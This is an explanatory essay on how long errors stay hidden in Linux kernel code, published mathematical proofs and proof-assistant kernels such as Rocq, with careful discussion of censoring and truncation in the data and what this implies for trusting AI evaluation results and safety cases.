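# How long errors stay hidden in proofs, verified software, processors and cryptographic code, and what this means for trust in AI safety cases

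## What is a hidden error, and how is its hiding time measured?

Referees read proofs, reviewers read code, engineers run test programs for weeks on a new processor, and in some projects a computer verifies every step of a proof that a program does what it should. Errors get through all of these checks. Some are found within days and some after decades, and in the meantime people build on the flawed work. That delay matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a checked result. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers publish test results and written arguments that their systems are safe, and customers and governments act on them.

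Suppose a storage company adopts a file system with a machine-checked proof that a crash cannot destroy saved data, and a year passes with no reported errors. That should reassure the company a good deal if errors in such software usually surface within a month, but very little if they usually take five years, because the first year would then probably have been quiet whether or not the software contained errors. The company therefore needs to know how long errors of this kind tend to stay hidden and how anyone worked that out, since the errors that nobody has found yet are missing from every count.

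### Terms

A *trusted artifact* is a proof, program, chip design, test result or safety argument that people rely on without rechecking it. For example, the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones and many servers, is a trusted artifact for every company that ships it. A *latent error* is an error that was already in the artifact when people accepted it and that the people relying on it don't yet know about, such as a missing check in a kernel function that has been running on their machines for ten years.

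Some artifacts come with stronger guarantees than review and testing can give. A *specification* is a written statement of what a program or design must do. For a sorting routine, it requires the output to contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. *Formal verification* is a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification, in this case for every possible list and not only those tested. The guarantee depends on the specification being right. If it requires ascending order but not the same items, a routine that always returns an empty list passes. The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be correct for the result to hold but that the proof does not cover. For the sorting routine, it includes the processor, the program that checked the proof and, usually, the compiler that turns the source code into machine instructions.

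A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a railway company might argue that its signals can never let two trains onto the same stretch of track, and cite the design, the failure records of the parts and the test runs. An *evaluation result* is a claim, based on measurement, about what an AI system can do or tends to do under a stated test set-up, such as that a model completed 12 of 100 break-in exercises with certain tools and two hours for each. AI safety cases often use evaluation results as evidence, so an error in the measurement can lead to an error in the argument.

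### Wrong from the start, or out of date

Suppose a company concludes from such a test that its model cannot carry out a serious break-in, and the conclusion turns out to be false. If the scoring program had marked successful break-ins as failures, the conclusion was already wrong when the company published it, and the error was latent. The conclusion may instead have been right when published and become false half a year later, when users gave the model better tools and it succeeded. This is *obsolescence*, in which a correct claim later becomes false because the system or its surroundings change.

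Each year that many people use an artifact and report nothing wrong gives them some reason to think it has no latent error, because they have had more chances to run into one. But its surroundings also have more time to change, which can make it out of date. An old and heavily used artifact can therefore be both well tested and stale, and a single expiry date cannot express both facts.

### Four dates

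The *hiding time* of an error is the time from its introduction to its discovery. Records often omit the date of discovery and give the later date of the fix or public announcement instead. The two dates can be far apart, as they were for one bug in the Linux kernel.

The program ethtool reads a network card's statistics from the kernel in steps. It gets the number of statistics, sets aside memory for that many, and then fetches their names and values. If the number grows between steps, the data may run past the end of the memory, as Pressman (2025) explained in *ethtool: Avoid overflowing userspace buffer on stats query*. Pressman sent this fix to the kernel's developers on 8 December 2025. The bug's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-68795* (2026), followed on 13 January 2026.

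Kernel developers had known of the problem for much longer. A patch for one network driver described the same kind of overrun in February 2012, and Hutchings (2012) replied on the networking mailing list that several ethtool operations had it too. In March 2016 Hutchings turned down a general fix, so Keller (2016) concluded that the individual drivers would have to keep their counts constant. *net: ethtool: Fix out-of-bounds copy to user* (Ding, 2023) proposed another general fix, and the maintainers asked for changes.

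Pressman's patch traces the bug to the first entry in the kernel's current version history, which dates from April 2005, so the bug is older than that by an unknown amount. Counting from April 2005, it lasted 20.7 years until the fix, but it was hidden for less than seven years if the 2012 exchange is taken as the end of its hiding time. One can also dispute that it was an error from the start. Alexander Duyck, reviewing Ding's patch, held that drivers should not change the number of statistics, and on that view the kernel's code was sound until someone wrote drivers that did. Hutchings had already given a reason to think otherwise. A user can rename a network device between two steps, and the later step then reads from a different card, even if each driver's count never changes.

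### How a tag dates a bug

Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, lists a buffer overflow in ethtool as the longest-lived of 125,183 kernel bugs, at 20.7 years. Qu does not name the commit, but the subject and dates match Pressman's fix. The study relies on how kernel developers record bug fixes. They keep the source code in git, which stores every change as a *commit* with its own identifier, date and author. A developer who fixes a bug describes the fix and adds a line beginning with "Fixes:" that gives the identifier and title of the commit that caused the bug. According to Triplett (2013), a message of 27 October that year, the 2013 Linux Kernel Summit agreed on this form mainly so that people and programs could tell which older versions needed a fix. Keller (2014), in *doc: update SubmittingPatches about the Fixed tag*, proposed adding it to the kernel's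 instructions for contributors.

Qu wrote a program that searched the whole history for such lines and calculated the time between the two commits that each line connects. One example is a bug in netfilter, the kernel's packet-filtering code. The kernel counts how many of its parts are using each connection record and frees the record when the count reaches zero. In August 2006, Patrick McHardy fixed a deadlock in netfilter, but after his change the code could in one situation raise the count twice and lower it only once, so the record was never freed. Florian Westphal fixed this in August 2025 and named the 2006 commit in the tag, which gives a hiding time of 19 years. He had to run one test in a loop for about twenty minutes to trigger the bug.

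The tag is better evidence of a bug's origin than the SZZ algorithm, which researchers usually use when developers have not recorded the cause. SZZ starts from the lines that a fix changed and traces them back to earlier commits. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) compared six versions of the algorithm with 76,046 tagged pairs from the kernel and found that it cannot trace 17.47% of the fixes at all. Developers can also tag the wrong commit, but tags come from people who understood the bug.

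After removing records with impossible or same-day dates, Qu had 123,696 bugs. The mean time from introduction to fix was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7 years. Within a year, 57% of the bugs were fixed, but 13.5% lasted over five years and 4.2%, or about 5,200 bugs, lasted over ten. These old bugs raise the mean to three times the median. The median is more useful for estimating how long a typical bug lasts, while the share lasting over ten years is more useful for judging whether a ten-year-old program still contains bugs.

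Hiding time varies with the kind of bug. Race conditions, which are faults that appear only when two operations overlap in an unlucky order, lasted 5.1 years on average, with a median of 2.6. Deadlocks, in which parts of the system wait for each other forever, lasted 2.2 years. A follow-up post, *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026), gives 5.0 years for race conditions and 2.4 for deadlocks. It offers a plausible reason for the gap, which is that a deadlock eventually hangs the machine and gets noticed, while a race may corrupt data silently. The categories are rough because Qu's program assigned them by keywords in the commit messages, and it left about 68,000 bugs unclassified.

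All of these times end when the bug was fixed. Qu refers to discovery, but git does not record when someone first noticed a bug. In the ethtool case, more than a decade passed between someone noticing the bug and the fix.

### Bugs that nobody has found yet

Qu also grouped the bugs by the year they entered the kernel, and newer bugs seem to disappear far faster than older ones. The last column in the table is an addition to Qu's figures, derived from the dates when the tag came into use (October 2013) and when Qu searched the history (6 January 2026).

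| Year introduced | Bugs fixed so far | Mean time to fix | Fixed within a year | Times to fix that the record can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,033 | 9.9 years | 0% | about 3 to 16 years |
| 2014 | 3,991 | 3.9 years | 31% | up to 12 years |
| 2018 | 11,334 | 1.7 years | 54% | up to 8 years |
| 2022 | 11,090 | 0.8 years | 69% | up to 4 years |

The data end in January 2026 and include only bugs that had been found by then. A kernel bug introduced in 2022 that will stay hidden for ten years is therefore missing from them. Qu points this out and calls it *right-censoring*. It makes recent artifacts look better than they are.

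Statisticians use that word more narrowly, for cases that the researcher knows about but in which the event has not happened yet. When the unfinished cases are missing from the data and nobody knows how many there are, statisticians call it right truncation. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, illustrate it with people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Anyone in that group whose symptoms began on 31 March must have died within days. Their average time from symptoms to death is therefore shorter than for those who fell ill on 20 March, even if the disease took the same course in both. Qu's table likewise leaves out bugs that had not yet been fixed, so its averages could fall even if the kernel had not improved.

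Excluding cases that are still open can make the median time look too short. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) describes a simulation in which the true median survival was 25 units of time and about 31% of cases were still open when observation ended. Excluding the open cases, as happens in effect when only fixed bugs are listed, gave a median of 22. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method that includes each open case for as long as it was under observation, gave 25.09.

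That remedy needs a list of the open cases. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) had one for a narrower question in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, which studied how long 6,464 catalogued kernel vulnerabilities each took to fix in six long-term versions of the kernel. If a version still lacked the fix when the study ended, they could count it as an open case because someone had already found the vulnerability. No such list can exist for errors that nobody has found. They also warn that dates of introduction are approximate and that publication can lag behind the fix.

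Qu regards the share of bugs fixed within a year as the fairer comparison, and treats its rise to 69% as real progress. This share is less distorted than the mean, but it is still distorted, because its denominator counts only the bugs fixed so far. Write *F*(*t*) for the share of all bugs, found and unfound, that someone fixes within *t* years. For the 2022 bugs, the data give at best *F*(1)/*F*(4), not *F*(1) itself. If people had fixed 80% of the 2022 bugs by January 2026, the true first-year share would be 0.69 × 0.8, or 55%. Fixing about 3,100 more bugs from 2022 would lower the 69% to the 2018 group's 54%, which late finds have had four more years to lower. Seaman and colleagues point out that the data contain no information about the proportion of delays longer than the longest one they could have recorded. A fitted curve can supply an estimate of that proportion, but the estimate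 depends on the curve's assumed shape.

### Bugs that were gone before the records began

The first row of the table shows no bugs from 2010 fixed within a year because the tag did not yet exist in its present form. *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history* (Corbet, 2022) traced its first use to October 2013, when a bug from 2010 was already about three or four years old. A developer who fixed such a bug in 2010 or 2011 had no tag to write, so Qu's search could not find the fix. This is *left truncation*, in which errors found before record-keeping began are missing from the data. Alligon and colleagues show that ignoring it makes survival look longer than it was, and here it removes the bugs that developers caught quickly. The mean of 9.9 years for the 2010 group is therefore weak evidence about the kernel of 2010. It is close to the middle of the range that the record can hold, and fixes made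 at a steady rate would have produced a similar mean.

The tag also spread slowly. In LWN's *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release*, the number of tags that name a bug from an earlier release rises from 2 in version 3.12 to 104 in the next version, 1,208 in 4.20 and 2,112 in 6.0. Smackerel of Opinion (2019) found the tag on almost 12.5% of all commits in version 4.20, after a steady climb. Many quick fixes from 2014 and 2015 therefore carry no tag, while the fix for a 2014 bug that survived until 2022 was much more likely to have one. So the 31% for 2014 is too low as well. Left truncation makes hiding times look too long in the old groups, right-censoring makes them look too short in the new ones, and together they would produce a table of this shape even if hiding times had not changed. Some real improvement is likely, since automated testing of the kernel grew a great deal in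 these years, but the table doesn't show how much.

### Why the fixes of 2025 give a higher mean

Before searching the full history, Qu looked only at bugs fixed in 2025. Those 9,876 bugs had stayed hidden for a mean of 2.8 years and a median of 1.0, and 19.4% had lasted over five years, compared with 13.5% in the full data. Qu attributes this to the year's mix of new bugs, caught quickly, and very old ones that finally surfaced and raised the average. The networking code supports this explanation, since its bugs averaged 5.2 years among the 2025 fixes and 2.9 years over the whole history, which is consistent with developers clearing a backlog. Graphics bugs averaged 1.4 years in both.

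The pooled mean of 2.1 years is probably too low, because fixes made early in the record could not show long hiding times. For example, a program might gain 100 bugs every year, of which 80 are fixed at once and 20 after exactly ten years. The true mean is two years. In the twelfth year developers fix 80 new bugs and 20 old ones, so the mean for that year's fixes is also two years. Pooling all twelve years gives 960 quick fixes and only 40 slow ones, because no slow fix could occur before the eleventh year, and the mean falls to 0.4 years. The kernel's record has the same defect in a milder form. All bugs older than April 2005 carry the date of the first commit in git, which had collected 355 fixes when Corbet counted in 2022. A fix made in 2014 can therefore show an age of at most nine years, while one made in 2025 can show twenty. The mean for 2025 may be too high if that was an unusual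 year for old bugs, so the two means are best treated as a rough range.

### What else the record leaves out

By Qu's count, only about 28% of the commits that mention a fix carry a proper tag, and tagging varies between groups of developers. The networking developers insisted on tags before others did, according to error27 (2025) in *Fixes tags in networking*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN. error27 adds that many other groups now fold a late correction into the original commit before release, which leaves no separate fix to count. Comparisons between parts of the kernel partly reflect these customs. Qu also refers to vulnerabilities, although only 158 of the 125,183 records have a number from the public vulnerability catalogue and most of the rest are ordinary bugs.

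Many of the bugs also never reached a user, which matters more for hiding times. Corbet found that 2,112 of the 2,784 tagged fixes in version 6.0 were for bugs in earlier releases. The others, nearly a quarter, repaired mistakes made during the same development cycle. Those mistakes were never hidden errors in an accepted artifact, and leaving them out would raise Qu's median. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) leaves out such mistakes. It uses a separate collection of 90,760 fixes and, for each of 53 releases, counts only the fixes that came after the release date. On average, 42% of these came within 200 days of the release and 58% came later.

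After the first 200 days, the running total of fixes grows roughly with the cube root of time, so a release with 1,000 fixes after one year would have about 2,000 after eight. If every bug had the same constant *discovery rate*, meaning the chance per day that someone finds it while it is still hidden, the total would level off much sooner. It most likely keeps growing because people find the easy bugs early and are left with hard ones. Shape of Code also considers that users keep putting the kernel to new uses, which trigger mistakes that the old uses did not.

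Unlike verified programs, the kernel as a whole has not been proved to meet a specification. Engineers review changes to it, automated tools test them, and a vast number of machines run the result. Researchers have also measured hiding times in other unproved code, including the cryptographic library OpenSSL and the browser Chromium. A machine-checked proof should leave fewer errors than review, testing and use do. The remaining errors won't necessarily be easier to find, because the proof will have removed many of the easy ones and people who trust it may stop looking.

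## How long do errors stay hidden in published mathematical proofs?

Mathematicians have no common record that links mistakes to corrections, as the kernel's "Fixes:" tag does for bugs. Someone who finds a mistake in a published proof may write a correction or only mention it to colleagues. The evidence on how long errors stay hidden therefore comes from a few small counts of wrong papers and from individual cases, some of which computers found in 2026.

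A theorem may still be true when its proof is wrong. If one step of the argument fails, the proof no longer supports the theorem, but often someone finds another way to prove it. Showing that a theorem is false requires a counterexample, which is a case that meets all of the theorem's conditions but not its conclusion.

### How many papers contain an error?

One much-discussed estimate, that a third of papers contain an error, is based on one mathematician's reviews. George Bergman, an algebraist at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed newly published papers for *Mathematical Reviews* and was one of its few reviewers who read them closely. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through 51 of Bergman's reviews and judged that 17 reported an error. Lamport counted any incorrect statement in a proof or result that the paper's author had believed to be correct. He excluded misprints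 and meant to exclude mistakes that were easy to correct.

For about ten years, Lamport told audiences that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) wrote that he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. Of 51 reviews by Bergman, 17 reported errors, but only 8 (16% of the 51) reported a wrong result. In two of those eight, the theorem was wrong because it relied on another paper in which Bergman had also found an error. Lamport then looked at all 84 of Bergman's reviews. Of these, 28 (again a third) reported errors, and 11 (13%) reported wrong results. The other 17 reported a fault in the argument without showing that the theorem was false.

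A later version, *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022), keeps these numbers and calls the data meager. If the 84 papers were a random sample, they would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere between about 24% and 44%. But they all come from Bergman's specialty, ring theory. A less patient reviewer would have found fewer errors, and Bergman may have missed some. Lamport also had to guess what each author had believed. When he reclassified the first 51 reviews about 25 years later, he was encouraged to get the same total. This is weaker support than it seems, because he could not decide about one review and counted it as error-free to match the old total.

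Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an automated search for errors on more than 65,000 papers, far more than Bergman could read. The papers came from arXiv, the site where mathematicians post their work, often before a journal accepts it. Among the fields that the search covered completely, dynamical systems had the highest error rate, at 11.4%, while category theory had 6.1%. These figures depend on the program's accuracy, as Lamport's depend on Bergman's. Missed errors lower the rate and false alarms raise it, so part of the difference between fields may come from how accurately the program checks each.

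The rate also depends on what counts as an error. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) covers the main theorems of 50 papers that this leading journal had published since 2020. The researchers translated each statement, without its proof, into the language of Lean, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks proofs people write in it. They then had AI models look for mistakes. In seven papers the theorem was false as printed because an assumption was missing. One of them, from 2021, bounds a probability by an expression containing the logarithm of a number. If that number is 1, the logarithm is zero and the bound fails, so the theorem should have required the number to be at least 2.

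Seven out of 50 is 14%, close to Bergman's share of wrong results, but the two figures measure different things. Nearly all of the missing assumptions were trivial and would take only a few words to add, so Lamport would hardly have counted them. Browning and colleagues also started with the theorems easiest to state in Lean, and they did not check the proofs. These counts differ too much in method to combine into one rate, but they make it likely that real mistakes affect at least several papers in every hundred.

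### Cases with two dates

The mathematician and cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein keeps a list of published proofs in which someone later reported an error. He writes in *Proof errors* that Wikipedia's similar list consists mainly of old examples and can give the impression that the problem has disappeared. The table shows seven of Bernstein's cases from outside cryptography and a famous older one, Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map.

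| Author and claim | Published | Error reported | Years between | State of the claim when the error was reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, the four-colour theorem | 1879 | 1890 | 11 | Unproved (proved in 1976) |
| Roos, a theorem about limits in abstract algebra | 1961 | 2002 | 41 | False |
| Baker, a step in a proof about entire functions | 1970 | 2018 | 48 | False |
| Roby, a lemma in algebra | 1976 | 2024 | 48 | Apparently false |
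| Nakamura and Uhlmann, a theorem in *Inventiones Mathematicae* | 1994 | 2003 | 9 | Unproved |
| Alesker, a theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics* | 1999 | 2007 | 8 | Unproved |
| Biss and Farb, a theorem in *Inventiones Mathematicae* | 2005 | 2009 | 4 | Unproved |
| Brandão and Plenio, a result in quantum information theory | 2010 | 2022 | 12 | Unproved |

Each interval ends when someone published the problem. Bernstein warns that the works on the list were not necessarily the first to point it out, so a problem may have stayed hidden for less time than its listed interval.

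The eight intervals have a mean of about 23 years and a median of about 12, but neither measures how long a typical error lasts. Bernstein does not claim that the list is complete, and it is more likely to include an error in a well-known theorem than one that the author corrected within a month. The list is also right-censored, like the kernel's records, so the shorter intervals for the four papers published after 1990 are not evidence that mathematicians now find errors sooner. The table shows only that an error can last for four decades or more, even in a result that other people use.

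Much of Kempe's proof remained useful after its error was found. Kempe recoloured parts of a map to free a colour, and in 1890 Percy Heawood found a map on which this method fails. Heawood then used the same method to prove that five colours are always enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken also built on Kempe's ideas when they proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

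### A false step that lasted 48 years

In a 1970 paper, Noel Baker relied on a false claim without stating it. The paper dealt with entire functions, which are functions given by a power series that converges everywhere in the complex plane. Examples are polynomials and the exponential function *e*<sup>*z*</sup>. Baker wanted to prove that an entire function that is not a polynomial cannot have two separate *completely invariant* regions. A region is completely invariant if the function sends every point in it back into the region and sends no outside point into it.

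The preimage of a region is the set of all points that the function sends into it, and it may be one connected piece or many separate ones. Baker's argument assumed that if two regions do not overlap and have no holes, the preimage of at least one of them must be in separate pieces.

The assumption is correct for *e*<sup>*z*</sup>, the most familiar example, so a reader who tested it there would have found nothing wrong. This function is never 0, and its values repeat whenever *z* moves by 2π*i*. If a region has no holes and does not contain 0, its preimage therefore consists of infinitely many separate pieces, each 2π*i* above the last. Two regions without holes that do not overlap can't both contain 0, so at least one of them has a preimage in separate pieces.

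Julien Duval eventually found a flaw in the general argument. In 2018 Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith showed that the argument can't be repaired, because the assumption is false. For the function *e*<sup>*z*</sup> + *z*, there are infinitely many non-overlapping regions without holes, each with a connected preimage. By then other mathematicians had used Baker's argument to extend the result, so Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith also published a summary of the affected papers.

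Citing a theorem with a flawed proof does no harm if the theorem is true. But mathematicians who reuse the method of proof also copy its mistakes, and they may apply it where the conclusion is false. In Baker's case the error spread through reuse of the method, so a search for papers citing the theorem would not have found every affected paper.

### Why trusted arguments go unchecked

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal for work in algebraic geometry, gave an explanation in 2014 that fits this history. In a sentence that Bernstein quotes, he wrote that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. Checking seems less worthwhile when the author's reputation and the familiar pattern already suggest that the argument is sound, and when the work could take weeks.

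A key lemma in a paper Voevodsky wrote in 1992 and 1993 was wrong. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and built on it, but he discovered the mistake only in 1999 or 2000, while he was lecturing on the material and a colleague, Pierre Deligne, was checking every step. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications.

Wide use did not expose the error in Roos's theorem either. Amnon Neeman, who published the counterexample in 2002, remarked that many people had known and used the theorem since 1961. Every computer that runs a program such as the Linux kernel also tests it a little, but a mathematician who cites a theorem does not check its proof again, and notices an error only if the theorem leads to a conclusion that conflicts with something else. Such a conflict may never arise if the theorem is true and only its proof is wrong, so many citations can be weaker evidence that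 a proof is correct than a single reading by someone like Bergman.

### Why retractions are a poor measure

The list of cases can't give the average time that errors stay hidden. Retractions are numerous and have clear dates, and Joëts and Mignon studied the time to retraction for 25,480 papers from all fields. But we would learn little about mathematics from such a broad average. In experimental science, journals often retract papers because of fabricated data or other misconduct, and these cases can take a very different course from an honest mistake in a proof.

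Mathematicians also tend to leave flawed papers in place. Of the errors in the table, Neeman reported Roos's in a new article with a counterexample, and Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith did the same for Baker's. Both articles corrected the record without a retraction. Joseph Grcar measured how often journals publish corrections to mathematics papers, but Lamport mentions that Grcar thought published corrections reveal few of the errors.

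In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes asking an AI model to check an algebra paper that he and a former student had published in 2023. The model found that the proof of one theorem was wrong but that the theorem still seemed to hold. The former student had pointed out the same mistake a few months earlier. The error thus stayed hidden for about three years, at least from the authors, and a study of retractions would have missed it. Castillo-Ramirez adds that many mistakes known to experts are never written down.

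The date of a retraction may depend more on the authors and the journal than on the error. For instance, Daniel Biss retracted a 2002 paper in 2017, but people may have known of the problem for part of that time, as with the ethtool bug.

### What machines found in 2026

*Formalising* a proof means rewriting it in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Experts used to need years to formalise a single large theorem. In 2026 AI systems became able to do it in days or weeks, which made it possible for the first time to check a whole body of old literature line by line.

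The largest such project concerned the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the classification is a complete list of the simple ones, from which all finite groups are built, much as whole numbers are built from primes. Its original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The company Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of AI agents under its direction formalised the classification in 24 days. Most of the problems the agents found in the articles were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and forgotten conditions, but 34 were serious enough for Axiom to call them "noteworthy deviations" from the published record. Bernstein, citing Axiom's paper, says there were counterexamples to more than 30 published claims.

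The most substantial problem was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the 1986 proof depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The error had been there for 40 years. Axiom then proved the theorem another way, so the theorem and the classification still stand, although many of the published claims leading up to them were false.

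This is less surprising given that the classification had been in use for decades and many mathematicians had worked with the groups on its list. If a simple group were missing, somebody might well have come across it, but only someone who read a long article closely could find an invalid step deep inside it. The 34 serious problems are also few for a proof of this length. Even if each were in a different article, they would affect about 7% of the 500 articles, well below Bergman's third. The comparison is loose, however, because Axiom needed only the parts of each article that the proof uses.

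Axiom's software also flagged a gap in a fifty-year-old proof by the game theorist Robert Aumann. A gap is a step that does not follow from the earlier ones. Unlike a counterexample, a gap alone is no reason to think the theorem is false.

Formalisation does not always uncover errors. Also in 2026, an AI model at Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was working on the same task, had already been 99.9% sure that the proof was right. He wrote in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing". In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) compared selected parts of the machine's version with the original papers and found no difference that established an error in those papers.

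One likely reason for the contrast with the classification is that number theorists had studied this proof intensively, and Anthropic's model followed a detailed exposition from 1995. The check was also less complete than a line-by-line reading. Asher found that some intermediate results in Lean cover only the special case that the proof needs, so the formalisation would miss an error in a paper's general version. A successful machine proof therefore supports the final theorem much more strongly than it supports the papers behind it.

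In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard also wrote about a run of AI discoveries in July 2026, including counterexamples for two famous problems. One disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The other answered a question that Alexander Grothendieck had asked about 60 years earlier, and its formal proof took only about a thousand lines. Neither counts as a hidden error in this section, because nobody had published an accepted proof that either counterexample contradicted.

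The essay contains one small example of a hidden error. Buzzard asked two AI models to write an exposition of a standard theory, and read the result himself. A checking tool from another company then found a counterexample to a claim in the exposition. The mistake was in the exposition, not the theory, but Buzzard had missed it in a passage about a well-known construction, where Voevodsky would have expected a reader to be least careful.

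### Errors found without formalisation

An AI model can also look for mistakes in an ordinary paper without translating it into Lean. Castillo-Ramirez tried this on a few dozen published papers. The models reported mistakes in five, and all five reports were correct. In some cases the models found a counterexample, which showed that the theorem itself was false. Castillo-Ramirez sees this approach as useful because he can often confirm a reported mistake in minutes, while certifying a whole proof might take weeks. He does not know how many errors the models missed in the other papers, so the result gives only a lower limit for the error rate in his sample.

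*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the AI checker OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven new OpenAI preprints written with AI. Each preprint was about a central problem in its field. OpenAI's own reviewers had missed the mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived revision, but all eleven papers would have counted as wrong by Lamport's definition if the mistakes were hard to correct.

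Two other cases from the same work show that errors can survive repeated reviews. Twelve rounds of checks by three AI systems found no error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. OSVerify found an error that affected three places and suggested how to fix them. In another manuscript, an AI model had repaired a faulty proof and three further AI reviews had found no more errors, but OSVerify then found a second one that again invalidated the proof. Twelve reviews give much less assurance than twelve independent ones if the reviewers tend to overlook the same things. This also applies to human referees who had the same training and trust the same authors.

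OpenAI released a further 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Buzzard reported in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), also on Xena, that three of them had been retracted over a sign error by 12 November. That is 0.4% of the papers, but so soon after publication the figure mainly reflects how few of them anyone had read closely. None of the three came with Lean code. Of the 290 results that did, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have believed that a machine had checked its main result.

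## How often do proof checkers accept something false?

Lean code can show that a theorem is true only if the program that checks the code works correctly. Some bugs in such programs have let them accept false statements. It is easier to study how long these bugs stay hidden than how long errors in papers do, because the developers of one proof assistant, Rocq, keep a public register of its critical bugs.

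### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A formal proof has too many small logical steps for people to write them all out. In the widely used proof assistants Rocq, Lean and Isabelle, they type short commands, like an instruction to simplify an equation, and a large body of software works out the missing steps. A much smaller program, the *proof kernel* (unrelated to operating-system kernels such as Linux), then checks each step of the finished proof against the rules of logic. If a bug in the larger software produces an invalid step, the kernel rejects the proof. Users therefore have to trust the kernel and whatever it runs on, but not the software that built the proof.

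Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, traces this design in *50 years of proof assistants* to Edinburgh LCF, which dates from 1975. Its programming language had a special data type for theorems, and only the rules of inference could create one. Kernels in this tradition are small. On Isabelle's mailing list in 2012, Mark Adams put the kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light at about 500 lines of code and most others at a few thousand.

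A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets a proof assistant accept a false statement. One false statement is enough to prove any other. Suppose the assistant has accepted both "7 is prime" and "7 is not prime". From the first, it follows that either 7 is prime or 2 + 2 = 5. The second rules out 7 being prime, so 2 + 2 = 5. The same argument works for any other claim. People who find a soundness bug usually demonstrate it by proving *False*, a standard statement in proof assistants that should never have a proof. Proofs that don't use the bug are as good as before, but the assistant's acceptance of a proof no longer shows that it is one of them.

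### Rocq's register of critical bugs

In 2024, the developers of Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025) released version 8.20 with a register of 56 critical bugs found since version 8.0, from 2004. They had fixed 50 of these, including one that probably nobody could have exploited, and six were still open. Only eight entries give calendar dates for both the bug's introduction and its fix.

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | Years |
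|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting axioms in the library of real numbers | June 2002 | October 2004 | 2.4 |
| Template polymorphism: two parameters at the same level | May 2006 | October 2011 | 5.4 |
| Template polymorphism: wrong limit on how a type may be used | May 2006 | January 2014 | 7.7 |
| Template polymorphism: missing constraints | May 2006 | August 2019 | 13.2 |
| Template polymorphism: more missing constraints | May 2006 | November 2019 | 13.5 |
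| Two kinds of type treated as the same | May 2008 | September 2010 | 2.4 |
| Records: missing check that a definition terminates | May 2014 | July 2016 | 2.2 |
| Records: a second gap in the same check | September 2014 | March 2016 | 1.5 |

The bugs stayed hidden for a mean of 6.0 years and a median of 3.9, but four of the eight come from a single change, template polymorphism, which Hugo Herbelin added on 23 May 2006. Rocq sorts types into levels so that no type can contain itself, which would lead to a paradox. Template polymorphism lets one definition serve at several levels. All four of its bugs lasted more than five years, while the other four lasted less than two and a half. The long hiding times in this small sample thus come from one difficult feature, and fixing one of its bugs did not mean that the next would soon be found.

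The bugs without introduction dates are likely to be older on average, because old changes are harder to trace, and some of them probably stayed hidden for a long time. Four of the fixed bugs have a question mark for their introduction, and two entries give only "a long time ago". Developers fixed another bug in December 2008 that had probably been there since version 5.10, from the 1990s. But some bugs affected only one release, such as a memory fault in version 8.13.0 that developers fixed in 8.13.1.

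Two of the six open bugs have been in Rocq since version 8.1, released in 2007. The register names the people who found them, so they are no longer hidden. Triggering one requires an expression with a very large number of arguments, and the other will probably do no more than crash the program unless someone deliberately exploits the bug. Leaving such bugs open is reasonable if users want their own proofs to be right, but riskier if a proof comes from someone who gains by cheating.

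The register also rates the risk of hitting a bug by chance. About 15 entries have a rating such as "low" or "unlikely", and 14 have none. A few bugs were much easier to hit. In versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2, any calculation with Rocq's library for large numbers was wrong on 32-bit computers. Another bug made one of Rocq's fast evaluators compare the wrong parts of function types. Its risk is rated "systematic", meaning that it was expected to occur every time the affected situation arose. It still lasted through twelve successive versions, from 8.5 to 8.16, so ordinary use evidently did not expose it quickly.

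### The searches of 2026

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 search for soundness bugs, with tips from experts. It found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Until then, the pace in Rocq had been about one a year. The register's 56 entries in twenty years average nearly three a year, but they include other problems, such as conflicting axioms in libraries. That same month, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, wrote about Lean's good record.

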